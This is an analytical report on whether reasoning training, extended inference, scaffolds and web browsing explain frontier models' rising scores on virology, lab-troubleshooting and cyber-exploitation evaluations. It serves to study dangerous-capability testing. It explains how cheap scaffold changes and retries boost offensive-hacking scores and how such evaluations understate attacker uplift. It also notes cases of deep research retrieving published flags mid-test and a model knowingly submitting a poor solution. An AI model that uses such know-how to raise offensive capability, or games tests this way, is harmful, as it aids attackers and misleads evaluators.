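The first model to beat the median virologist SecureBio tested was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. SecureBio concludes that reasoning models did not give AI its edge over virologists.

AISI's results agree, although it used different questions with written answers. Models first beat biologists with PhDs on its general biology questions at the beginning of 2024, and experts on its text-based troubleshooting questions in the middle of that year. The experts scored 44% on biology troubleshooting and 38% on chemistry. OpenAI's one-choice virology test offers weaker support, because GPT-4o's derived score of 41% is just above the human average of 40%.

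After the first model passed the experts, the best score on AISI's biology troubleshooting questions rose by about another 40 points. Reasoning models were available for most of that period. But AISI does not name the models behind its trend, so outsiders cannot compare the later top scorers with models of the same date that lacked reasoning training. Reasoning training could therefore have caused most of the later rise or little of it.

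When models overtook experts also depends heavily on how well the experts did. SecureBio's virologists scored 22.1%, which a model from early 2024 could beat. OpenAI's scientists had a median score of 42% on ProtocolQA, where o1 reached only 24% at the end of 2024. Both results are compatible with steady improvement, and neither shows that the first model to beat the experts was a turning point in ability.

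### Whether images held the models back

Image input cannot explain o1's gain over GPT-4o on virology, because both models could read images. It also cannot explain the gains on the short-answer tests, because o1-preview did not accept images but still matched o1 on ProtocolQA and scored highest in the o1 family on BioLP-Bench, at 36%.

Images could still explain why some abilities arrived later than others. AISI's picture-based questions cover problems a novice would meet at the bench, such as recognising colonies in a dish, dealing with contamination or reading an instrument. Models first outperformed experts on these questions in mid-2025, a year later than on text. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks. Only the last is much higher than the 44% they scored on text, so higher expert scores probably do not explain the whole delay. AISI also says that before mid-2025 the models'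 advice was far worse than a PhD student's.

Accepting images was not enough, since GPT-4o did so throughout the year in which models passed experts on text but not on pictures. Adding reasoning training did not bring immediate success either, since o1 could read images from December 2024. In April 2025, shortly before models overtook the experts on pictures, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which can crop or transform an image while reasoning. They can therefore apply checking habits to visual evidence by enlarging part of a photograph and looking again. If that made the difference, reasoning training and better image handling both contributed. However, AISI does not identify the model that first succeeded, and an ordinary improvement in image processing would fit the dates equally well.

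Separate scores for text and image questions would help settle this. Experts find the two about equally hard. They score 21.1% on the text-only part of SecureBio's test and 22.1% on the whole test, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Models seem to do much better on the text. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4, a reasoning model, scores 60% on the text-only questions in the version developers use and 71% in the consumer version. No model in the table above exceeds 52% on the full test.

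That card does not include a score for Grok 4 on the full test, so some of Grok 4's advantage may come from the model itself. If o3 had also scored 60% on the 101 text questions, its overall 43.8% would imply a score of roughly 36% on the 221 questions with images.

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio also gave it two text-only tests built on the same pattern, and it scored 56.2% on the one about molecular biology and 64.7% on the one about human pathogens. Images therefore probably still lower the models' scores, but these tests cannot determine by how much because their questions differ. However, a model without reasoning training had already beaten the median virologist in February 2024 on a test in which more than two thirds of the questions contain an image. Weak image handling delayed models' success on AISI's pictures but did not prevent them from outperforming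 some experts on visual problems.

### Where the tests stood in 2026

By spring 2026, the leading models all exceeded some of these human baselines but still fell short of others. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on SecureBio's test, higher than every expert who had taken it, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), every model shown exceeds 22.1% on virology, the baseline that OpenAI now uses instead of 40%, but all score below the experts' consensus of 54% on open-ended ProtocolQA.

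Models' tacit knowledge has improved slowly. When OpenAI counted only the questions GPT-5.5 answered, the model scored below the consensus baseline of 80%, a gain of less than 8 points in the 14 months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model running several lines of reasoning in parallel, passed the baseline with 81.67%. The additional inference also raised the model's score on a set of biochemistry questions from 32% to 39%.

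OpenAI has also added a harder open-ended test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, changed several steps in any that came from publications, and wrote three questions about each. Twelve other experts with PhDs took the test, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. The procedures are not available online, so a high score is less likely to come from material the model has read.

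The same thresholds provide little evidence of how much reasoning a model needs. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a model that OpenAI deploys at low reasoning effort. This model also exceeds the virology baseline and falls short of the ProtocolQA consensus, and it is the first Instant model that OpenAI treats as highly capable in biology.

Specialist training can also raise laboratory scores. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 with further training on life-science data. On OpenAI's private test of laboratory work, which includes troubleshooting, this model scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. It used fewer tokens than GPT-5.5, so longer inference cannot explain the gain. OpenAI does not say whether the extra training used examples to imitate, rewards for correct answers or both. The gain did not extend to virology troubleshooting,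 the one risk test on which the model scored below GPT-5.5. OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology.

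## Comparisons that hold the model or its base fixed

Most of the comparisons so far are between different models, so differences in size, data or tool use could explain part of the gap. On/off comparisons avoid this problem by testing the same model with and without extended reasoning. On a large test of software exploitation, extended reasoning nearly tripled GPT-5's score but gave three other models only modest gains. On laboratory questions, it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one of four tasks. These comparisons measure the effect of extended inference, not the full effect of reasoning training.

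### Extended reasoning on CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source software projects, all of which developers had already repaired. The agent receives the code from before the repair and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. The attempt succeeds only if the same input doesn't crash the repaired version, so a computer can check every result. The median project has about 387,000 lines of code, and human experts need roughly five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

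Wang and colleagues turned extended reasoning off for most models on the full test to save money. Every model used OpenHands, a general-purpose coding scaffold, for up to 100 turns per task. The scores below, except Claude Sonnet 4's, come from adding up the published counts of solved tasks.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Score on 1,507 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 17.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 11.9% |
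| GPT-4.1 | Not available | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 7.8% |
| o4-mini | Medium | 2.5% |

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on a random subset of 300 tasks. Its score rose from 7.7% (23 tasks) with minimal reasoning to 22.0% (66 tasks) with high reasoning, a gain too large for chance to plausibly explain. On the full test, the eleven models they tried solved a combined 27.2% of tasks, so GPT-5 with high reasoning came fairly close to their combined score on its own.

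Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B gained much less. Wang and colleagues describe these gains as modest, and Claude Sonnet 4's as slight. With 300 tasks, a score near 20% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so a small gain could be due to chance.

The models may have gained different amounts because they could reason for different lengths. Wang and colleagues limited the two Claude models to 2,048 tokens of extended reasoning per turn, about a thirtieth of the 64,000 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in Epoch AI's comparisons. Qwen had at most 4,096 tokens for a whole response. Wang and colleagues list no limit for GPT-5. Over 100 turns, a Claude model could still have reasoned for about 200,000 tokens, but never for long about any one decision. The modest gains therefore show the effect of a little extra reasoning per turn, and the Claude models might have gained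 more with a higher limit.

GPT-5's gain may also look large because its starting score was low. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model without reasoning training. The difference is only 24 tasks and could be chance, but one would expect the newer model to be ahead. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 to depend on its reasoning, switching most of it off would leave it worse than a model built to answer directly. GPT-5 with high reasoning scored 14 points above GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and nearly 13 points above GPT-4.1, so correcting for the low starting score makes little difference.

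Memorisation probably explains little of this. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of vulnerabilities solved between those disclosed before and after a model's training data ended, for any of the four models they could check. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning solved 7.7% of the earlier ones and 8.0% of the later ones.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 search the current versions of 431 projects for unknown vulnerabilities. GPT-5 with high reasoning found 22, while GPT-4.1 found 7. They did not repeat the search with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from extended reasoning rather than other differences between the two models.

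### A reasoning model that scored 2.5%

o4-mini has had reasoning training and can't run with its reasoning off, yet it solved only 37 of the 1,507 tasks. Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation. No user was there to answer, so the attempt ended early. They did not see this habit in any other model.

The low score is therefore a poor measure of the ability of o4-mini, which had done well in OpenAI's own exploitation tests. A sentence in the instructions telling it not to wait for approval might have changed the result completely. o1 had a similar problem in METR's tests, where it often misused the tools. In both cases the model and the scaffold were mismatched, so a comparison of final scores would have wrongly suggested that reasoning training did little or even harmed performance.

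CyberGym also gives a reason to doubt that programming skill automatically carries over to exploitation. Wang and colleagues tested three 32-billion-parameter models that other teams had specially trained to fix software bugs using OpenHands. All three did well on a well-known software engineering benchmark, but none solved more than 2.0% of the CyberGym tasks. They are much smaller than the leading models, which may be part of the reason.

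### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor

Users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet can switch its extended reasoning on or off and limit its length. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* confirms that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason this way. Anthropic tested the model in both modes where possible, but published few hazardous-task results that compare the two.

The most useful ones come from LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological research by FutureHouse. Anthropic varied the length of Claude's reasoning on four tasks:

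- ProtocolQA, finding the error in an altered laboratory procedure
- FigQA, interpreting scientific figures
- SeqQA, working with DNA and protein sequences
- CloningScenarios, planning how to assemble pieces of DNA

Of the four tasks, longer reasoning improved the score only on ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting. Looking for an error in a procedure is close to the checking that reasoning training encourages. The flat result on FigQA fits Epoch AI's suspicion that weak image processing limits what reasoning can add. The flat results on the other two tasks are more surprising, because those tasks seem to call for careful step-by-step work. Claude had no bioinformatics software in this test and may have been unable to handle long sequences accurately however long it reasoned.

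Anthropic also had experts grade Claude's answers to 33 questions about biological weapons. Claude beat the human experts on 17 of them, about the same as its predecessor, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The graders noticed that extended reasoning often did not seem to improve the answers. Anthropic warns that hand grading makes these scores somewhat variable, and 33 questions are too few to detect a small benefit from reasoning. Still, the graders' observation fits the virology results, where broad knowledge seemed to matter more than reasoning.

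Anthropic does not give separate exploitation scores for the two modes, but it does compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI assumed that these two models share a base. If they do, the comparison also tests the combined effect of reasoning training and any extended reasoning the newer model used.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
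|---|---|---|
| Easy exploitation tasks | 11 of 23 | 13 of 23 |
| Medium exploitation tasks | 2 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Cybench | 14 of 34 | 15 of 34 |

The newer model is ahead on every row, but only by one or two tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for which Anthropic did use extended reasoning, the two models scored about the same. None of these differences is comparable to the 34-point rise in OpenAI's professional exploitation score between o1 and deep research at about the same time.

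The exploitation gains may have been small partly because Anthropic allowed 30 attempts at most of its own tasks and counted a single success as enough. If reasoning training had doubled the success rate on a task from 10% to 20% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 30 would have risen only from 96% to almost 100%, so the test would have missed most of the improvement. Anthropic did notice greater reliability in attacks on running programs, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more consistent on challenges that the earlier model had already solved.

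Even if Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the same base as the earlier model, it must have used some additional training data, because the newer model was trained on public material up to November 2024, a month after the earlier model's release. The extra data should have helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes it harder to attribute the small gains to something that held it back.

### Tests of defensive security work

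*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning helps models with work that security teams do every day. The benchmark, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, has 609 questions about records of what malicious software did on an isolated computer and 588 about published reports on attackers and their methods. Each question can have several correct options, and a model earns the point only if it selects all of them and no others.

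Models correctly answered 23–34% of the malware questions and 43–53% of the threat-report questions. Reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did not show the large advantage they have in programming and mathematics. Larger and newer models tended to do better. Deason and colleagues suggest that developers had not trained the models to reason about security analysis, and that training on security data and worked examples of such reasoning might help.

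Their explanation is reasonable and fits the doubt that Bengio and colleagues expressed about reasoning outside mathematics and programming. The strict scoring should magnify small improvements, as on the virology questions, so the lack of an advantage is more informative.

But the benchmark can't show that longer reasoning is useless for this work. Deason and colleagues compared different models at their default settings rather than one model with its reasoning on and off. Meta's Llama models, which had no reasoning training, wrote most of the questions before experts reviewed them. Deason and colleagues acknowledge that this could have raised the Llama models' scores, which would make the reasoning models' advantage look smaller. The models' ability to read the threat reports may also have limited their scores as much as their ability to reason about them. They scored 5 to 10 points higher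 when given the reports as text instead of page images.

*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. Averaged over five runs, the model scored 78.40 with it and 81.65 without it. The score is an average of eight measures, and only two of them, both simulated network intrusions, test attacks. The rest cover tasks such as recognising phishing messages and finding and repairing insecure code. The overall score therefore doesn't show whether extended reasoning helped or hurt on the intrusions.

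Zhang and colleagues conclude more generally that reasoning models do not outperform their non-reasoning counterparts on cybersecurity tasks. That conclusion rests partly on mistakenly counting GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions as reasoning models. GPT-4.1 scored 63.90 and the smallest version 47.50, which lowers the group's results. The result for Claude doesn't depend on this grouping and is fair evidence that extended reasoning adds little when the task is mostly sorting things into two categories.

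Neither benchmark is a good test of a jump in performance on hazardous tasks, because recognising an attack is much safer than carrying one out. They are more useful as evidence that reasoning does not raise every score in a field equally. Someone who saw only exploitation results might expect large gains on all security work.

### DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and training on security tasks

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 should test reasoning training better than any on/off comparison, because the two share a base model, but the evidence on hazardous tasks is poor.

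*PACEbench* (2025) includes both models in a test of practical exploitation, but its results can't settle the question because the researchers classified R1's result as an outlier. They suggest that the company hosting R1 may have had an unstable service or limited the rate of requests, or that R1 may have refused tasks it recognised as attacks. Any of these would lower the score regardless of how well R1 could reason. They attribute V3's difficulties to its small context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. V3 could hold 64,000 tokens, compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 200,000, so it lost information from the early stages of an attack. R1 had the same window as V3, so the two would have been well matched if R1's result had been usable.

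Other security tests include only V3 or only R1. Wang and colleagues tested V3 but not R1 on CyberGym, while Deason and colleagues discuss R1 without comparing it to V3. The most direct evidence from an open model is Qwen3-235B's modest gain on CyberGym, but it concerns only extended inference.

Another approach would be to reward one model for solving capture-the-flag tasks and compare its scores before and after training. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes training agents on such tasks. But a gain from this practice is evidence for reasoning training only if the training rewards correct results. If the model instead learns to copy successful attempts, the gain shows the value of good examples.

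OpenAI also trained a model directly on capture-the-flag tasks but gave no score for it before that training, so the gain can't be measured. Even a clear gain would not show whether general reasoning training, on mathematics and programming, could have produced it. The claim that one advance raises several dangerous abilities at once depends on skills carrying over from those fields to security, which training on security tasks can't demonstrate.

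### What remains when reasoning is off

Suppose a developer could test a model before reasoning training, and then test the trained model with its extended reasoning off and on. The total improvement would be the sum of two differences:

total = (trained, on − trained, off) + (trained, off − untrained)

An on/off comparison measures only how much the trained model's score changes when reasoning is turned on. If a model scores 5% before reasoning training, and afterwards scores 18% with reasoning off and 20% with it on, the on/off gap is 2 points while the total improvement is 15. Reasoning training can therefore have a large effect even when the on/off gap is small. Training can also lower the model's score with reasoning off, as it may have done for GPT-5.

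On CyberGym, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9% with extended reasoning off, not far below GPT-5's 22.0% with high reasoning. Sonnet 4 also beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 6 points with extended reasoning off for both, so that setting can't explain the improvement. More reinforcement learning might, because a model that has learned to check its work and recover from errors can still do so in short steps. A better base model or more practice with coding tools might explain it equally well.

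By 2026, models could reach very high exploitation scores with thinking turned off. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later completed AISI's 32-step cyber range, that it ran the capture-the-flag and vulnerability tests with the setting "no thinking". The model had ten attempts at each of 35 Cybench challenges, and every attempt succeeded. It also solved 83% of the 1,507 CyberGym tasks with one attempt at each.

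Mythos Preview could still reason with its built-in reasoning mode off, because Anthropic gave it a "think" tool that let it write out its reasoning between actions. The tool did much the same thing as the built-in mode, so testers can't tell from a setting's name whether a model had the chance to reason. Anthropic does not report scores without the tool or with the built-in mode on, so the results don't show how much Mythos Preview reasoned or how much the reasoning helped.

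OpenHands has a similar tool, so some models in the CyberGym comparison may also have reasoned while their extended reasoning was off. Even without such a tool, a model can explain its plan in ordinary text before each command. On CyberGym, an agent can also submit an input, see that nothing crashed and change the input, which may reveal a mistake that longer reasoning would have caught. This could be one reason the Claude models gained less on CyberGym than they do on mathematics tests, where they get no such feedback.

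Switching reasoning on also may not make a model reason throughout a task. The 2025 Claude models that Wang and colleagues tested reasoned at length only after a message from the user, not after the output of a tool. In an ordinary agent run, such a model might plan carefully at the start and then issue dozens of commands without reasoning at length again. Wang and colleagues avoided this by disabling the Claude models' built-in tool use in both conditions. This made the comparison fairer, but most users would not use the models that way.

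A model without reasoning training may still have learned from a reasoning model's outputs, so it is not always a clean starting point either. For example, Wang and colleagues tested the March 2025 revision of V3 on CyberGym, and that version may have improved by learning from R1's outputs.

Comparing a model with reasoning on and off measures only part of what extended inference can do. CyberGym gave every model the same 100 turns whether its reasoning was on or off. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the budget while keeping the model and scaffold fixed. The agent had to find a vulnerability without a description, demonstrate it and repair it. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 0.4% of 615 tasks with a budget of $1 per task, 19.2% with $10 and 34.1% with no cost limit, although each run was limited to 90 minutes.

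This is a larger gain than GPT-5's on CyberGym, and it required no change in training or reasoning mode. Part of the gain comes from letting the model finish, since more than half of its runs had reached the $10 limit. A larger budget pays for more searching, testing and reading, as well as more reasoning. Doubling the budget barely helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, which succeeded on 10.4% of tasks with $5 and 10.6% with $10. Shi and colleagues also found that when a task failed, starting again without guidance usually failed too, because the agent tended to repeat its mistakes.

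## Scaffolds, tools and web browsing

New models often arrive with new scaffolds, so a score can rise between generations even if the model has barely improved. On a set of easy exploitation tasks, a better scaffold raised GPT-4o's score more than switching to o1-preview did. But once a scaffold works well, replacing it with another good one usually makes little difference. Web browsing also raised deep research's exploitation scores, mainly because the model found published solutions to the tasks.

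### How a scaffold changes a score

A scaffold can limit a model's performance by hiding information or stopping the model too early. InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking tasks at high-school level, came with a scaffold that allowed ten actions per task. It showed the model only its last five actions and cut each result to 500 characters. Agents often found the flag but had no action left to submit it. Allowing a few more actions fixes that failure without making the model better at hacking.

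A scaffold's instructions also affect performance. In a common scaffold called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats, often writing down a thought before each action. Other scaffolds have the model write a plan first. Both kinds of scaffold get an ordinary model to do some of what a reasoning model does unprompted, so part of the gain from them comes from extended inference.

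A scaffold can also raise the score by restarting failed attempts, an effect that pass@k measures. Retries help more if the model reads the record of its failure and rewrites its instructions before trying again.

Finally, a scaffold can have the model choose among several possible actions. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one such scaffold, Triframe. Before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then runs only the highest-rated action.

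If a model proposes the right step 80% of the time, two independent proposals are both right 64% of the time, and exactly one is right 32% of the time. A rater that picks the right proposal in three quarters of the mixed cases raises the step's reliability to 88% (64% + 0.75 × 32%). The chance of completing ten such steps rises from 11% to 28%. If the rater only guesses, reliability stays at 80%, so the method works only if the model can tell good actions from bad ones.

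### Large gains on easy tasks

Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, showed how much the original InterCode-CTF scaffold had held models back. They dropped 15 tasks, most of which needed online material that was no longer available. With the original scaffold and one attempt at each of the other 85 tasks, GPT-4o solved 30%, the older GPT-4 solved 47% and o1-preview solved 57%. Ten attempts raised GPT-4o's score only to 50%.

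The researchers then let the model see its full history, installed software it had kept trying to use, and made it write commands in a fixed format. With these changes and ReAct instructions, GPT-4o solved 83% of the tasks, 33 points more than it had solved in ten attempts with the original scaffold. This gain was larger than o1-preview's earlier 27-point lead over GPT-4o.

Their best agent solved 81 of the 85 tasks, or 95%, within five attempts. GPT-4o chose the actions, and o1-preview wrote a single plan partway through each attempt. When GPT-4o wrote the plan instead, the agent solved 79 tasks, so the reasoning model contributed little. Without the fixed command format, the agent solved eight fewer tasks. Because the agent used o1-preview only for planning, the experiment doesn't show whether a reasoning model would have kept its lead if both models had used the better scaffold.

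The previous best result came from EnIGMA, a more elaborate scaffold with interactive security tools, which solved 72 of the 100 original tasks. The improvement is smaller than the difference between 95% and 72%, because Turtayev and colleagues later dropped 15 of those tasks. If EnIGMA failed all 15, it solved 85% of the rest.

The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without working on the tasks, it got nine right. But it needed only one or two turns for seven of them, which suggests that these were simple. Memorised answers would have helped GPT-4o in both scaffolds, so they probably explain little of the difference between its two scores.

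This result casts some doubt on OpenAI's figure of 19% for GPT-4o on high-school exploitation tasks. Although OpenAI's scaffold lacked the worst faults of the InterCode-CTF scaffold and the tasks were different, GPT-4o could probably have done much better on easy tasks in 2024 than its published score indicates. InterCode-CTF has no professional-level tasks, so the result doesn't show whether a better scaffold would have helped with those.

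Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how cheaply an attacker could make such improvements in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model small enough to run on modest hardware, and gave it no outside help. It solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF test tasks in one attempt. Eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, costing less than $36, raised its score to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

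Having the model revise its instructions after each failure was the most effective method, and worked better than just retrying. More rounds within an attempt also helped, but with diminishing returns, because the agent often repeated the same command without making progress.

Much of the gain comes from comparing several attempts with one. An attacker analysing a copy of a program can restart as often as needed, but a live system may lock an account or block further connections after a failure. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker facing a live system has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computing power. One way is to fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts. Training on just 33 of them raised its score on new tasks, but training for twice as long made its solutions less varied and lowered its score over many attempts. Because this method changes the model,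 the gain counts as coming from training rather than from the scaffold.

### Smaller differences between good scaffolds

Over two weeks, AISI took a scaffold that already worked and improved its command-line tool, its instructions and the way the agent handled long tasks. A leading model's score on AISI's cyber development set rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's account does not make clear whether it tuned the scaffold on some of the tasks it used to measure the gain. If it did, the improvement on new tasks may be smaller.

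The best scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. A better scaffold can therefore replace much of the extended inference, and a test with a small token budget may miss abilities that a more efficient scaffold would reveal.

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds on CyberGym, a large test of real software vulnerabilities, and all four had similar success rates. The average cost was about $2 per task. Two of the scaffolds were general coding agents, OpenHands and OpenAI's Codex, and the other two, EnIGMA and the Cybench agent, came from work on capture-the-flag tasks. OpenHands tended to combine several commands in one action, while the capture-the-flag agents more often wrote scripts.

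However, the four scaffolds succeeded on different tasks. Together they solved 18.4% of them, nearly twice as many as the best scaffold alone. Four attempts with any one scaffold would also have produced some of this gain, so not all of it is evidence that the scaffolds have different strengths. But an attacker who can check whether an exploit works could use all four, and a test that relies on one scaffold would underestimate that attacker.

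METR also found no clear difference between scaffolds when it measured time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model completes with a given probability. It compared its own general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant, and quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

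The companies' scaffolds may have done no better because people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run by offering further help, although no user was there to accept it. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a different conclusion using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models on tests of software engineering, web use and scientific work. After they adjusted for the test and the cost, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. In some cases, a specialist scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost.

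Gundlach and colleagues' finding depends heavily on the general scaffold they used for comparison, in which the model does everything by writing Python code. They acknowledge that a different baseline would have changed many of their results, and that the specialist scaffolds may be too closely fitted to particular tests to be useful elsewhere. The leaderboard also has no exploitation test. METR, by contrast, compared scaffolds that were all reasonably good at long software tasks. The two results are compatible if an unsuitable scaffold lowers performance a lot but suitable ones perform similarly.

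AISI's results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, suggest that scaffolds used to matter more. AISI compared the best scaffolds built by outside developers with a minimal ReAct agent. The outside scaffolds' advantage peaked in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model in the minimal scaffold did not match the best agent of the previous generation, so a tester could have produced what looked like a generational improvement by changing only the scaffold.

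The gap has since narrowed. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds have become less useful, the benchmark has become too easy, or developers have not yet adapted their scaffolds to newer models. Another possibility is that newer models have learned in training to do the planning and checking that scaffolds used to prompt. The gap peaked around the time of the first reasoning models, which is weak evidence for this explanation.

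In an experiment from before reasoning models existed, METR (2024) found that training had a larger effect than scaffolds. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 raised performance on moderately easy agent tasks by 26 points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own improvements to the instructions, tools and inference had a smaller effect. METR described its effort as modest, so more work on the scaffold might have narrowed the difference.

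### When a scaffold suits one model better

METR's test of o1 is the best-known case of a scaffold changing which model scores higher. o1 did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold but better in an adapted one. According to the results OpenAI published, the adapted scaffold had o1 choose among six options at every step, and o1 then performed about as well as people who had two hours per task.

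But METR's result for Claude came from the simple scaffold, while o1 could choose among six options. Claude might have improved with that choice too. The test therefore shows that o1's score depended heavily on the scaffold, but not that o1 was the better agent or that it gained more than Claude would have.

The adapted scaffold was still far from ideal, partly because METR did not know what tool format OpenAI had used in training. Suppose a model solves 30% of its tasks and, as METR estimated for o1, 70% of its failures are spurious. If fixing the tools turned every spurious failure into a success, the model's score would rise to 79% (30% + 0.7 × 70%). That is an upper limit, because some of those attempts would have failed later for other reasons.

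Later models provide better evidence that a scaffold's effect depends on the model. METR developed Triframe for o1-preview and thinks it suits reasoning models in general. In preliminary measurements, however, GPT-5 did better with Triframe, while Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the simpler ReAct. Both models have had reasoning training, so reasoning training alone does not determine which scaffold works best. Gundlach and colleagues also found that switching from the general scaffold to a specialist one on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, improved some models' performance and worsened others'.

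A developer can also train a model inside the scaffold that customers will use, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect Anthropic may do with Claude Code. Reinforcement learning would then reward the model for using that scaffold's tools well. Someone who later tested the model in the same scaffold could not tell how much of the score came from training and how much from the scaffold, because the developer had designed each to fit the other.

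### Web browsing and published solutions

OpenAI tested deep research on the same public exploitation tasks with and without web access. The table gives the scores for the released model.

| Level | Twelve attempts, no browsing | Twelve attempts, browsing | One attempt, browsing | One attempt, browsing, without runs that found hints or solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
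| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

With twelve attempts, browsing added 10 points at the high-school level, 36 at the collegiate level and 23 at the professional level. OpenAI read the records and found many runs in which the model had come across crucial steps, or the flag itself, in published accounts of the same task. The gains are therefore less impressive than if the model had used the web to learn general techniques.

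OpenAI then removed those runs and recalculated the scores for a single attempt, because some tasks no longer had twelve usable runs. The collegiate score fell by almost 18 points and the professional score by 12. Both were then within the margin of error of the scores without browsing.

Allowing twelve attempts makes this problem worse, because the model needs to come across a solution only once. If it has a 10% chance on each attempt, it has about a 72% chance over twelve. This may be why browsing added so much to the collegiate score with twelve attempts.

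Removing the runs is an imperfect correction. It could make the model look worse than it is, because some of those runs might have succeeded without the hint. It could also make the model look better, because a search is less likely when the model solves a task quickly, so the remaining runs would include too many easy successes. OpenAI also had to decide what counted as a hint, and it did not count published solutions to other tasks, which a human contestant might reasonably study. The correction can rule out a very large benefit from browsing, but not a small one.

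Including the browsing scores would exaggerate the improvement between generations. The collegiate score rose by 42 points from o1 to deep research without browsing, but would appear to have risen by 78 points if deep research could browse. Web access would account for almost half of the larger rise, and much of that contribution would come from published answers. OpenAI said it would block sites that contain answers and build new tests that have never appeared online.

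A model that can find and apply a published account of a weakness in the target is useful to an attacker, even if it could not have discovered the weakness itself. OpenAI's correction is appropriate for measuring what the model can work out, but it understates how much the model could help an attacker exploit a known weakness.

Browsing added little on the laboratory troubleshooting tests, but it helps more when the task is to find information. AISI attributes much of the progress in AI-assisted design of plasmids (small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) to agents that can retrieve information and use specialist software. The models AISI tested still struggled to complete a design from start to finish.

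### How much of a jump scaffolds could explain

OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 and deep research with the same scaffold, so an improvement in the scaffold cannot explain the difference between their scores. The scaffold may still have suited deep research better, because OpenAI had trained that model to use tools. Instructions to think before each action might have helped GPT-4.5, as they helped GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF. But to close the gap, they would have had to raise GPT-4.5's score on hard tasks from 2% to 47%, and the largest gains from scaffolds came on easy tasks.

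AISI's two-week experiment gives a rough idea of how much a scaffold change could contribute when the model changes too. The best score on AISI's apprentice-level tasks rose by about 40 points between early 2024 and 2025. If AISI had improved its scaffold during that time, and this had added the same 10 points on those tasks, the scaffold would account for about a quarter of the rise. A tester who began with a poor scaffold could see a much larger effect. On InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o's gain from a better scaffold was large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a new generation of model.

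Compute comparisons also suggest that scaffolds matter. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning improved o1's performance on GPQA Diamond as much as about nine times more training compute would, which is within that range. The two figures come from different tests, though, and may partly measure the same thing, since having a model reason before it answers is one form of elicitation.

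Scaffolds are a poor explanation for the jumps in performance on laboratory troubleshooting questions. A model can answer these questions in a single reply, without running commands or recovering from failed actions, so a better scaffold has much less to improve.

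## Multi-step attacks: token budgets and the pace of progress

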